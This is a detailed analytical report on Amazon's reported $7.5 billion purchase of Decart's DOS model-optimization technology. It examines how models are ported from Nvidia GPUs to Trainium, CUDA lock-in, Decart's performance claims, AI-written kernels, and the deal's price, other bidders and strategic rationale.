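All three versions give the same result, apart from rounding. But if an engineer copied the GPU kernel's plan to Trainium step by step, most of the SRAM would stay empty and the core would load the same keys and values 64 times.

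The division of work among chips also has to change. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) describes Trainium2 servers in which 64 chips form a 4-by-4-by-4 grid with links between neighbors. The grid wraps around at the edges, so data needs up to six hops to reach another chip. A plan in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors suits that grid but may be needlessly restrictive with Trainium3's switches, so even a move within the Trainium family can require a new plan.

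Programmers also have to divide work among the cores of a single chip. Amazon's software can present several cores to the programmer as one. According to Patel and colleagues, expert kernel engineers want to control cores individually or in pairs, while most researchers would rather treat all eight as one. Trainium3 went on sale without the eight-core option, which Amazon did not plan to add until mid-2026.

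Number formats can decide whether a move is worthwhile. Trainium3's peak throughput is higher than the H100's in FP8 but about a third lower in BF16, so a compute-bound model running in BF16 on the H100 may have to switch to FP8 to gain anything from Trainium3. Some formats also exist on only one company's hardware, such as Nvidia's NVFP4. Diamant (2026) describes another in *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI*, a four-bit coding method built into Trainium4's circuits, and says it reaches 98% of the theoretical limit on precision. Anyone who stores weights this way will presumably have to convert them before moving to another chip.

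Each of these changes can alter the rounding, so the team has to check the model's output again, first layer by layer and then on the task it was built for.

### Why CUDA holds users

CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, includes a language for writing kernels, a compiler, debugging tools and large libraries of finished kernels. Goldman counts the years Nvidia spent building CUDA among the company's biggest advantages.

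Many people who never write CUDA code still depend on it. When a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices on an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch usually calls a kernel from cuBLAS, one of Nvidia's libraries. Modular's *Choosing the right kernel optimization tool* explains that Nvidia's engineers retune these libraries for every new generation of GPU, because a kernel that was fast on one generation may not be fast on the next. Even when code moves only between Nvidia's own GPUs, then, it may run without running fast, but Nvidia does much of the retuning for its customers.

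The libraries cover only the operations Nvidia has chosen to include. A company whose model uses an unusual kind of attention may have to write its own kernel in CUDA, and that kernel will run only on Nvidia chips. Modular sells a competing system and so has a commercial interest in stressing this problem, but Decart's megakernels for the H100 are a good example of it.

Patel and colleagues attribute CUDA's dominance mostly to the millions of outside developers who have added to it, and less to Nvidia's engineers. If they are right, a rival needs both good libraries and other people who publish kernels, report bugs and answer questions about its chips in order to catch up. Amazon is releasing most of its Trainium software as open source partly for this reason.

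How hard it is for a company to leave CUDA depends on what it has built. A company that runs a popular language model on standard software has little CUDA code of its own to replace, but one with years of hand-written kernels would have to rewrite them all. The second kind of company has the most use for something like DOS.

### How long does a move take?

DOS has to tune a model separately for each kind of chip. Decart calls DOS "hardware-agnostic", but says on its product page that DOS works by "tuning each model to every chip it runs on". Decart promises that DOS will cut each round of tuning from months to a few weeks.

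A lower cost of moving could matter a lot for medium-sized customers. Suppose a move cuts a company's chip bill by 25%. If the move costs $1 million in engineers' time, the bill must be more than $4 million for the company to come out ahead. If it costs $200,000, the bill only has to be more than $800,000. The company could also afford to move again when prices change, which is what Decart means when it tells customers to run "where compute is cheapest".

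There is no public case for checking how easily DOS moves models between chips, because Decart keeps most of its licensees secret. Knowing that a cloud provider had licensed DOS wouldn't prove much anyway, since the provider could be using it only on Nvidia GPUs.

Decart took several months to move Lucy to Trainium. It was still learning the chip, so a second model should be faster to move. But Decart also had close help from Amazon and was free to redesign Lucy to suit the hardware. A customer who wants to run the same model on a different chip can't redesign it.

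The work also seems to have been mostly manual, since Decart's engineers planned the mapping and wrote it in NKI themselves. Decart may have automated some of these steps since then, but it has not said which.

The speech company Deepgram provides the best public account of an outside customer's move to Trainium, and it did not involve DOS. Le Fil IA's *Comment Deepgram a optimisé son IA vocale à grande échelle* (2026), a machine-written summary of a post by AWS, describes how Deepgram and AWS engineers moved Nova-3, a model that transcribes speech, to Trainium2:

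1. They ran Deepgram's ordinary PyTorch code one operation at a time, to find operations that Trainium could not yet do and that fell back to the host computer's processor.
2. They compiled the model's encoder and decoder separately, each for inputs of a fixed size.
3. They compared the output of each layer with the same layer's output on an ordinary processor, then checked that the word error rate of the whole model still met Deepgram's standard.
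4. They replaced several layers with fused kernels from AWS's public library, measured the result and repeated the process.
5. They tried batch sizes from 1 to 128 to find the one with the highest throughput.

In the end, eight copies of the model ran on one small Trainium2 server. Deepgram could process 11 to 70% more audio per dollar than with its previous hardware. EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026) reports that the work took several months.

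These gains are much smaller than Decart's, but Deepgram compared Trainium with hardware it was already paying for, which is a harder test than a comparison with an untuned first version. The figures cover only recordings processed in bulk. A live service might gain less because it can't wait to fill large batches.

### How fast does DOS run language models?

Live video is Decart's specialty, but most companies that might license DOS run language models. Decart has published four figures for them.

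| DOS figure | Compared with | Model | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,600 tokens a second for "agentic inference" | Industry average of about 200 | Not named | Not named |
| 1,500 tokens a second | Nothing | gpt-oss-120b | Not named |
| 8 times as many tokens a second | "Baseline" | Not named | TPU, generation not given |
| Responses up to 3 times as fast per user | "Leading systems" | Not named | Apparently an Nvidia GPU, generation not given |

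The first comes from Decart's May 2026 announcement, as reported in The Next Web's *Decart raises $300M to put a real-time world model*, and the others come from the product page. In agentic inference, a model works on its own through a long series of steps, each of which can start only after the previous one finishes. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens takes over four minutes at 200 tokens a second and about half a minute at 1,600.

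Decart does not say whether 1,500 tokens a second is the speed for one user or the total for many. It is probably the speed for one user, because 1,500 would be a low total for a modern chip. A chart for Nvidia GPUs on the same page extends to 1,700 tokens a second per user and 70,000 per chip.

That figure is hard to reach for a single user. The model gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion of its weights for each token. Even if each weight took up only four bits, the chip would have to read 2.55 gigabytes per token. An H100 can read that much about 1,300 times a second at most. Decart must therefore have used a newer GPU, several chips together or *speculative decoding*, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. These are all good methods, but they cost different amounts, and Decart gives no cost for this result.

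The comparison with an industry average is weak because Decart doesn't say which services it averaged, and many of them presumably chose lower speeds to serve more users per chip. Decart also claims on its own page a threefold advantage over leading systems, which are stronger competitors than the average service. If that claim refers to a similar test, those systems reached around 500 tokens a second.

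Amazon's language model Ergo runs at 400 to 2,200 tokens a second, which is in the same range. Xie and colleagues report that Ergo uses 55 billion weights per token, nearly 11 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Generating 400 tokens a second with Ergo therefore requires reading almost three times as many weights, and doing almost three times as much arithmetic with them, as generating 1,500 with gpt-oss-120b. Speeds in tokens per second are hardly comparable between different models.

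Speed comparisons also mean little if one figure is per user and the other is per chip. *Amazon Acquires Decart for $7.5B to Cut AI Inference Costs* (Hart, 2026) reports that AMD's MI455X produced 21,333 tokens a second per GPU with the language model DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. This is a total for the chip, and could be shared by about 430 users who each get 50 tokens a second. It is 13 times Decart's best figure, but that figure is for a single user.

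InferenceX, an independent benchmark, avoids this problem by measuring each system at many settings, from serving a few users quickly to serving many users slowly. It covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Chen and colleagues used it for the cost comparison described earlier, in which Trainium3 ranked second to Vera Rubin at every speed tested. They also found that Trainium3 could produce the first token of an answer sooner.

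Decart's chart has the same form as the InferenceX charts and shows DOS ahead of a "market average" at every speed. But it doesn't name the model or the GPU, so readers can't compare it directly with the InferenceX charts.

Decart doesn't specify a baseline for either the eightfold gain on a TPU or the 30-fold gain on Trainium. The eightfold gain is also the only speed figure Decart has given for TPUs. There is less evidence for TPUs than for the other two kinds of chip that DOS supports.

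### PyTorch and vLLM on Trainium

Amazon has made the first part of moving a model to Trainium much easier without Decart's help. Until recently, PyTorch users ran models on Trainium through PyTorch/XLA, which collected a program's operations and compiled them as a group before running anything. Users had to add special markers to their code, and Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, write that this put off nearly everyone who tried it.

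In October 2026 Amazon released a public beta of TorchNeuron, which makes Trainium a standard PyTorch device. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) shows a training program in which the only change is an instruction to place the model on a device named "neuron". The program can run each operation immediately, which makes errors easier to find, or compile the model for speed. Engineers can still add their own NKI kernels. In April 2026 Google announced TorchTPU, a similar product for its own chips.

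The TorchNeuron beta has a limitation that affects speed. Its compiler needs to know the exact size of every input in advance and recompiles the model for each new size (Park, 2026, *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개*). Users therefore pad inputs to a few standard sizes. If a 600-token request runs in a program compiled for 1,024 tokens, about 41% of the positions are padding. TorchNeuron also works only on Trainium2 and Trainium3, so companies with older Amazon chips can't use it.

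EconoTimes adds that some PyTorch operations are missing and that FP8 support is still in private testing. The FP8 gap is serious because a compute-bound model that stays in BF16 leaves most of Trainium3's speed unused. Specialists can get around this by writing their own kernels, which is the sort of work DOS is meant to supply.

Chen and Patel used TorchNeuron on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks. They liked it, but they ran into a few bugs and judged it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". They also thought Amazon's profiler was much better than Nvidia's or AMD's, which should make hand-tuning easier.

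How much more speed specialists can gain depends on the model. In the session that Kazuya transcribed, Joe Rowell of Poolside described compiled PyTorch code on Trainium as "maybe 80% of the way there". Poolside has worked with Amazon for years and builds language models, whose operations Amazon's compiler was presumably designed to handle well. Lucy had far more to gain because it has a strict time limit for every frame.

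Language models can also run on Trainium through vLLM, which produced the InferenceX result. Amazon runs most of the inference for Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models, on Trainium. According to Patel and colleagues, as of December 2025 Amazon used its own version of vLLM for this, while Anthropic used its own serving software and wrote all its own kernels. So both companies could already run language models efficiently on Trainium before Amazon agreed to buy DOS. A company that wants to run a popular open model on Trainium can start with vLLM for free, so DOS has to be fast enough by comparison to justify its price.

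### XLA, Triton and Mojo

A compiler that works for every chip would make much of DOS unnecessary. XLA, which began at Google, comes closest to this. It takes a description of a whole model, fuses and reorders the operations, and produces code for CPUs, GPUs or TPUs. Amazon built Trainium's compiler on XLA.

Modular considers XLA strong at rearranging whole models but sees two weaknesses. Engineers have trouble controlling memory precisely, because XLA was designed to hide such details. And on GPUs, much of XLA's best performance comes from Nvidia's own libraries, which do not exist on other chips.

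Triton, a language for writing kernels in terms of blocks of data, gives programmers more control and manages most of the individual threads for them. Modular's Mojo goes further and lets programmers mix simple code with instructions for particular hardware. The same Mojo kernel can run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs because the compiler handles the differences between them. For example, the compiler turns a command that makes threads wait for one another into an instruction on an Nvidia chip, but removes it on an AMD chip, where the threads already run in step.

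Nvidia and AMD GPUs are fairly similar, though, since both have many small processors. Moving to Trainium is harder. A portable language could translate the attention kernel's individual commands, but the kernel would also need larger blocks, a different memory layout and a new schedule for the engines. These are choices about the algorithm that a person or a program still has to make for each chip. Modular's guide has no speed comparisons, so it is hard to say how much performance a portable kernel loses.

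### AI-written kernels

AI models can now make many of those choices. In *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp*, Hong, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested a program that uses language models to improve kernels for Trainium1. Trainium was a good test because little NKI code existed for the models to learn from.

Autocomp starts with a working kernel. It gives the models a description of the relevant Trainium instructions and a list of possible optimizations. The models generate plans, such as changing the order of two loops, and write code for each plan. Autocomp checks that the code gives the right answer, measures its speed on the chip and keeps the six best versions for the next round. With six plans for each version, two attempts at each plan and ten rounds, it can try about 700 kernels in one search.

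On six teaching examples from AWS, the results were on average 1.36 times as fast as AWS's hand-optimized code and 13.5 times as fast as what Amazon's compiler produced from PyTorch. The second figure supports the suspicion that Decart's 8-fold and 30-fold gains are due as much to slow baselines as to DOS. That figure also seems inconsistent with Rowell's 80%, but Hong and colleagues tested single kernels on the oldest Trainium, while Rowell was talking about whole language models that Poolside and Amazon had tuned for years.

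The harder test used nine kernels that AWS's experts had already optimized. Autocomp made these 1.9 times as fast on average. Most of that gain came from one kernel, a type of convolution, which became 17 times as fast. Without it, the average was about 1.4 times as fast, and no attention kernel became more than 1.36 times as fast. AWS's engineers had probably spent more effort on attention, which matters to every customer, than on that convolution. Hong and colleagues note that part of the convolution's speedup came from fitting the kernel to one input size.

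Hong and colleagues used GPT-5 and o4-mini, both more than a year old, so a current model would probably do better. In June 2026, AWS introduced Neuron Agentic Development, its own set of tools for writing Trainium kernels with AI. Chen and Patel credit AI coding agents with speeding up the Neuron team's work in general.

AI agents that write kernels are probably the biggest threat to the value of DOS's well-tuned kernels. If an agent can write a good kernel overnight, a customer has less reason to license one, and Decart's lead on any given chip will not last long. But a faster kernel only reduces the time spent running that kernel. If a convolution accounts for 5% of a model's running time, making it 17 times as fast saves less than 5% overall. Lucy's speed on Trainium also depended on keeping data in SRAM between operations, timing the exchanges between chips and changing the model itself.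 Nobody has published a test in which an AI agent did all of that for a large model. An agent that could do it would be just as useful to Decart's engineers as to their competitors.

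## Why did Amazon buy the technology, and what is planned for the team?

Amazon is buying DOS mainly to get more performance from its Trainium chips. It rents these chips to customers, uses them for its own AI services and now wants to sell them to other companies' data centers. Decart's team will join Annapurna Labs, but Amazon has said little about what the team will do there.

### What Amazon is buying

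Amazon announced the deal on 23 November 2026 under the title "Amazon to purchase Decart's AI optimization technology". It is buying the technology behind DOS and hiring Dean Leitersdorf, Orian Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev, along with their researchers and engineers. Amazon expects the technology to help customers train and run models faster and at lower cost, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon signs deal reportedly worth $7.5 billion for Decart technology* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Amazon, Decart'ın yapay zeka optimizasyon teknolojisini satın alıyor* adds that Amazon wants to use it to develop its own chips further.

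Dina reports, citing a person who spoke to Bloomberg, that the purchase does not include Lucy, Oasis or Decart's other models. Amazon is therefore taking the software and most of the people important to it, while Decart remains a company and keeps the models.

Amazon has made similar deals before. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* describes how Amazon hired the founders and other key staff of Covariant, a robotics start-up, and licensed its models without buying the company. The article compares this with Amazon's earlier "not-quite acquisition" of Adept, another AI start-up. Amazon wanted Covariant's models for its warehouses, whereas it wants Decart's technology for the software that models run on.

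The purchase was still awaiting regulatory clearance on 30 November, according to Peddie. Until it closes, Decart remains a separate company and can presumably keep working on Trainium as a partner, as it has since 2025.

### The price and how Amazon will pay it

Amazon has not published the price. Bloomberg's source put it at about $7.5 billion, nearly twice the $4 billion at which investors had valued all of Decart in May. Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026) gives "more than" $7.5 billion, while The Yeshiva World's *$7.5 BILLION DEAL* (2026), which draws on Israeli financial news, gives "up to" that amount. If "up to" is right, the sum Amazon has to pay is lower than $7.5 billion.

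At least part of the payment depends on Decart meeting specific targets over five years, Globes reports. The founders have promised to stay at Amazon for that long and will receive most of their money in the later years. Globes calls the five-year commitment exceptionally long, because founders tend to leave as soon as their contracts allow.

Reports differ on the form of payment. On 19 November, Globes' *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (2026) described a mix of cash and stock. Four days later, Globes described a payment in shares, but its estimate of the founders' tax bill assumed cash. i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026), citing Calcalist, described cash and stock paid in several installments.

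The targets are secret, so it is hard to tell how much risk Amazon is taking. For example, a target of keeping most of the engineers for five years would be fairly easy to meet, while one of making Amazon's own language models 30% faster on the next Trainium would protect Amazon much better if the technology disappoints.

The founders own about 64% of Decart, so they would receive $4.8 billion of the $7.5 billion price. According to Gilead (2026), in *אמזון רוכשת את דקארט וכ־100 עובדים בדרך להפוך למיליונרים*, about 100 employees can expect to share some $450 million, an average of $4.5 million each. That leaves about $2.25 billion, presumably for investors, or roughly five times what Decart raised from them. These figures assume that Decart's owners divide the full price in proportion to their holdings.

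### Amazon's reasons

Peter DeSantis, the head of Amazon's chips and AI models, said that "every leap forward in AI starts with getting more out of every chip". He mentioned training, reinforcement learning, inference and cheaper models for customers. Those would be reasons to buy almost any optimization software. The more specific reasons concern Trainium's position in the market, and most are inferred from other things Amazon has said and done.

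One reason for the purchase is that Trainium's software lags behind its hardware. Trainium3 does well on cost, but its standard PyTorch support is still in beta. Decart had already shown what specialists could do with the chip, and GeekRadar attributes the purchase partly to the shorter processing time for live video.

Slashdot's *Amazon In Talks To Buy AI Startup Decart For Around $7 Billion* (2026) points to Decart's promise to tune a model for a new chip in weeks instead of months. This could be particularly useful to AWS, because a customer who needs six months to move to Trainium might lose patience or get a better offer for Nvidia chips in that time. If the move takes three weeks, Amazon can show the customer real results on Trainium before the next contract comes up.

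Amazon also wants to sell Trainium outside its own data centers. According to Particle News, DeSantis told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Amazon was in early talks to sell the chips, and possibly complete racks of them, for use in other data centers. Jassy has since announced sales of Trainium3 for 2027. He has said Amazon's chip business runs at about $20 billion a year and could reach roughly $50 billion if Amazon also sold chips outside AWS.

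Peddie connects these plans to the purchase because outside buyers will care more about how easy the software is to use. Inside AWS, Amazon's engineers maintain the machines and can help a large customer tune its models, as they did for Decart and Deepgram. A company that installs Trainium in its own building has to do more of this work itself, and it would also be comparing Trainium with an Nvidia machine that already runs its CUDA code.

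Particle News reports, though, that the current generations of Trainium have largely sold out and that customers have already reserved the capacity for Trainium4. Better software therefore can't bring in many new buyers for now, but it can increase the output of the chips Amazon already has. In a fleet of a million chips, a 5% speedup would add as much output as 50,000 more chips, without the wait for manufacturing or the need for more data center space.

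Globes reports that Decart's technology also lets Amazon's processors produce more tokens from the same amount of electricity. A chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power, so finishing the same work sooner usually saves energy.

How much Amazon gains from a speedup depends on whether it charges by the token or by the hour. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service typically pay by the token, so if software makes the chips behind Bedrock 20% faster, Amazon can sell 20% more tokens from the same hardware. But with the same speedup, a customer renting Trainium servers by the hour would need only about 83 hours for a job that used to take 100. Amazon would lose about 17 hours of rent unless it could rent that time to somebody else, which is easy while its chips are sold out.

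### The other bidders

Nvidia, already an investor in Decart, held the first serious talks to buy the company, but the founders preferred Anthropic, according to i24NEWS. Anthropic offered about $6 billion in August and had nearly finished examining the company when it withdrew in early September, for reasons that are not public. Decart then tried to reopen talks with Nvidia, which declined. News of Decart's talks with Amazon came out in October.

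Anthropic would have paid in its own stock. Gilead (2026), in *אמזון או אנתרופיק*, notes that the founders might have been able to sell those shares after Anthropic's stock market listing. The offers also differed in the timing of payment and the terms for employees. Amazon's $7.5 billion is spread over five years and tied to targets, so its advantage over $6 billion in Anthropic shares may be smaller for the founders than the figures suggest.

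Calcalist also named SpaceX and Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, as possible buyers. Elon Musk called the report about SpaceX "fake news", according to Fortune (2026). Calcalist's sources in the negotiations had insisted that SpaceX was interested, so it is unclear how far any talks went.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn* describes interest from such different companies as evidence that the market had come to treat efficiency as a strategic asset. This is plausible, since Anthropic and Amazon both run large fleets of chips from more than one maker and would benefit from software that works on several kinds. But the two most knowledgeable bidders, Anthropic and Nvidia, did not buy Decart. Anthropic had examined the company closely and writes its own kernels for Trainium, and Nvidia had been an investor since at least May. Either may have had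 reasons unrelated to the technology, such as the price or the founders' terms.

Amazon's bargaining position was also stronger than the price suggests. By October, Anthropic had left and Nvidia had refused to come back, yet the reported price rose from around $7 billion that month to $7.5 billion in November. Perhaps Amazon feared another bidder would appear, or agreed to a higher headline price in exchange for the five-year conditions.

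### The team's place at Amazon

Nafea Bshara led the negotiations for Amazon, according to Globes, which describes him as the head of engineering in Amazon's chip operations. Bshara was born in Haifa, studied at the Technion and worked at the chip company Galileo, which Marvell later bought for $2.7 billion. He became vice president of technology at Marvell Israel, then co-founded Annapurna Labs in 2011.

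Bshara has been following Decart's work on Trainium closely and supplied the 80% MFU figure for Lucy 2 in May, so he could judge the team's abilities better than most buyers could. He also had some interest in judging them favorably, since a success on Trainium reflects well on Annapurna.

Decart has about 100 employees, according to i24NEWS and Gilead, although the English edition of Globes refers to "hundreds". Amazon has not said how many will move. Employees who sell or design products around Lucy may not fit Amazon's description of a team of researchers and engineers.

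DeSantis controls both Annapurna and Amazon's own AI models, which could matter more than it seems. The largest savings usually come from changing a model to suit the chip, but an optimization company can rarely ask its customers to do that. At Amazon, the Decart team will work for an executive who could tell the designers of its next model to choose layer sizes that suit Trainium.

Dean Leitersdorf gave scale, customers and infrastructure as the reasons for joining Amazon. DeSantis called Decart a "technologically fearless team". Neither described a project, a schedule or a product.

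### Where DOS could be useful

Amazon has named broad goals but has not specified which of its products and tools will use DOS. The right-hand column of this table is inference based on Decart's past work and how Amazon's software works.

| Area | What Amazon has said | What the team might do |
|---|---|---|
| Software for Trainium customers | Customers will train and run models faster and at lower cost | Add kernels to Amazon's public library and improve the Neuron compiler |
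| Amazon's own inference | The technology will improve inference performance | Tune the most popular models on Bedrock |
| Training | More efficient computing means better training and reinforcement learning | Speed up training runs and make them more reliable |
| Chip design | The technology will help advance Amazon's custom chips | Find bottlenecks that later chips could remove |

The most direct way for Decart's engineers to reach many customers is through Neuron. If they write a faster attention kernel and Amazon adds it to its public library, every customer whose model uses that kind of attention can benefit without hiring a specialist. Improving the compiler would reach even more people, but it is harder than writing a kernel for one operation, because a compiler change must not slow down thousands of models that its author has never seen.

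Decart's strength so far has been tuning one model at a time, with its engineers planning how data moves through the chip. Turning that knowledge into general compiler rules is a different job. An engineer might know that Lucy's activations will fit in SRAM if the chip's eight cores divide them equally, but a compiler would have to work out for any model whether the activations fit, how to divide them, and whether the extra exchanges between cores take longer than the HBM transfers they replace.

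Amazon would also have to decide how much of DOS to publish, since it is releasing most of its other Trainium software as open source. Kernels written for Trainium have little direct use on other chips, so publishing them would not help competitors much. Decart's methods for planning a model's layout might be more useful to competitors, so Amazon may prefer to keep those private.

Amazon controls the whole system behind Bedrock, which already runs mostly on Trainium, so it could start using Decart's software without asking customers to change anything. It would have to keep the models' output the same, which rules out distillation, but it could still use better kernels, better scheduling and, with careful testing, shorter number formats. How much DOS would add is uncertain because Decart has published little about language models and no language-model figure for Trainium.

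**Training.** In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so faster inference also speeds up this kind of training. If generating attempts takes 70 minutes of a 100-minute round, doubling the generation speed cuts the round to 65 minutes. DeSantis may have had this in mind when he mentioned reinforcement learning. Decart's early experience with failing clusters could also help, although most of it was on Nvidia machines.

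Decart's team could help Amazon design later chips, because engineers who write kernels learn where a chip loses time. On Trainium2, for example, the tensor engine often had to wait for slower engines, which Amazon improved in Trainium3. The team has probably joined too late to change much in Trainium4, which Amazon expects to start producing in the second half of 2027. It is more likely to influence the generation after that, which would arrive well within the founders' five years if Amazon keeps to its recent pace.

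Globes goes a little further than Amazon and reports that Annapurna will integrate the technology into both Trainium and Inferentia.

### DOS on Nvidia and Google chips

Decart marketed DOS as software that would let customers use whichever chip was cheapest. Amazon makes one of the chips DOS supports, Trainium, and has not announced whether it will continue to support the others.

Amazon has some reasons to keep supporting Nvidia GPUs. AWS rents out large numbers of them, so getting more performance from a GPU is as useful to Amazon as getting more from a Trainium chip. Many possible Trainium customers also start with a model tuned for Nvidia. Engineers who understand the GPU version can more easily work out what to change for Trainium, and a fair comparison between the two chips requires both versions to be fast.

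On the other hand, every improvement to the GPU version weakens the argument for moving to Trainium. If Trainium costs half as much per frame as a GPU and DOS makes the GPU 1.5 times as fast, moving to Trainium saves only 25% instead of 50%. Amazon might still want that improvement on its own GPUs, but it would have little reason to license it to other cloud companies.

Support for Google's TPUs looks least likely to continue. Google competes with AWS in cloud computing, and AWS does not rent out TPUs. Working on TPUs would also take Decart's engineers away from Trainium, Amazon's own chip. Their knowledge of TPUs could still help them with Trainium, since both chips have a few large cores.

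Companies that already license DOS have a more immediate problem, because some of them probably compete with Amazon. Even if Amazon honors the existing contracts, a cloud provider may not want a rival to know which chips it uses and how well it uses them. Tuned software also goes out of date quickly. A licensee could keep running its current version, but would need someone to write new kernels when Nvidia releases a new GPU, and the people who wrote the old ones will be at Annapurna.

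It is also unclear who will be responsible for those contracts, because Amazon is buying technology and not the whole company. Amazon could take them over, or Decart could keep them with a license to use DOS. The second arrangement would not help customers much if nobody at Decart could maintain the software.

Nvidia invested in Decart in May, partly, it seems, because DOS made Nvidia's chips more useful. Six months later Amazon, a competitor, agreed to buy the software. If Nvidia bought its shares at the $4 billion valuation and receives a proportional part of $7.5 billion, it will nearly double its money. That gain would matter little if DOS later helped Amazon win large customers from Nvidia. But Nvidia, which has many kernel engineers of its own, turned down a chance to resume talks, so it evidently did not consider DOS important enough to buy at the price Decart wanted.

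### Who will run Lucy and Oasis?

Decart is keeping its models, but the people who built them are leaving. Neither company has named anyone to take over Lucy and Oasis, which have customers. Streamers such as CodeMiko use Decart's technology on Twitch, TikTok and YouTube, and advertising companies use it too, Dean Leitersdorf told Fortune.

Both models depend on DOS for their speed, so whoever runs them will need it. Decart would presumably need a license from Amazon to keep using DOS, which it once owned. Lucy 2 also runs on Amazon's chips, so Amazon would supply both the hardware and the software for a product it chose not to buy.

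A small team could probably keep the current versions running for a while, but improving them would be much harder. Lucy's speed came from designing the model, the kernels and the layout on the chip together, and Amazon is hiring the few people who can do all of that. Decart could instead sell the models to a company that makes games, video tools or robots, if it can provide enough staff or documentation for the buyer to work with them. Decart could also close the services, so customers who have built products on Lucy would be wise to have an alternative ready.

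Amazon left Decart's models out of the deal, even though Decart now presents one of them, Oasis, as a simulator for training robots, and Amazon uses many robots in its warehouses. This suggests either that Amazon did not value the models highly or that excluding them made the deal simpler. Amazon can still build new world models with the same people.

### Is the technology worth $7.5 billion?

The price is about $75 million for each of Decart's roughly 100 employees, and about 20 times what Amazon paid for Annapurna in 2015. Decart has not disclosed its revenue, as Bishop pointed out, but even if Leitersdorf's "tens of millions of dollars" meant nearly $100 million a year, Amazon would be paying about 75 times annual revenue, which is extremely high by ordinary standards. Decart's outside customers may also leave now.

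The $7.5 billion price is better judged by how much faster DOS would have to make Amazon's chips than by DOS's license fees, which are clearly not why Amazon is buying it. Spread evenly over five years, the price is $1.5 billion a year, or 7.5% of the $20 billion a year that Amazon's chip business brings in and 3% of the $50 billion that Jassy considers possible. The purchase would pay for itself if the chips did that much more work at no extra cost and Amazon could sell all of it at today's prices. Good kernels often bring larger gains.

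But the calculation is too generous, because DOS can speed up only part of the business. The $20 billion presumably includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and some of the largest Trainium customers, such as Anthropic, write their own kernels. The table shows the result under two invented assumptions, that Trainium brings in half of the total and that half of Trainium's revenue comes from customers who would use Decart's work.

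| Annual revenue of the chip business | Part that DOS could speed up | Gain needed to earn $1.5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $5 billion | 30% |
| $50 billion | $12.5 billion | 12% |

A 30% gain across all those customers would be hard to achieve because many of them already run models that Amazon has tuned. A 12% gain seems realistic. The price therefore makes much more sense if Trainium grows quickly, which requires better software, among other things. If DOS helped bring in a tenth of the additional $30 billion a year, that would be $3 billion in annual sales, although Amazon would first need enough chips to sell.

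Another argument for buying the technology is that it saves time. Trainium's chief architect was surprised at how far Decart got in three to four months. Amazon could hire a hundred kernel engineers individually for far less than $75 million each, but there are few such people, and it would take years to form them into a team that works as well together. A chip generation lasts only a year or two, so software that reaches full speed a year late misses much of the period when the chip could earn the most.

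However, other teams, such as those at Odyssey and Anthropic, have done well on Trainium without DOS. The chip and Amazon's existing tools may therefore account for more of Lucy's speed than Decart's software does. If so, Amazon could have come closer to the same result by improving those tools and helping more customers use them.

AI agents that write kernels make this objection stronger. In five years, when the founders receive the last of their money, a customer may be able to have an agent tune a model overnight. Amazon would then have paid mostly for a head start, though the same people could also build and direct those agents.

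The five-year terms limit Amazon's loss if DOS disappoints, but they do less to keep the rest of the team. Published reports mention a five-year commitment only for the founders, and most employees will become millionaires. Decart depends on engineers who each understand the model, the kernels and the chip, and a competitor could hire several of them long before Trainium5 or its equivalent is finished.
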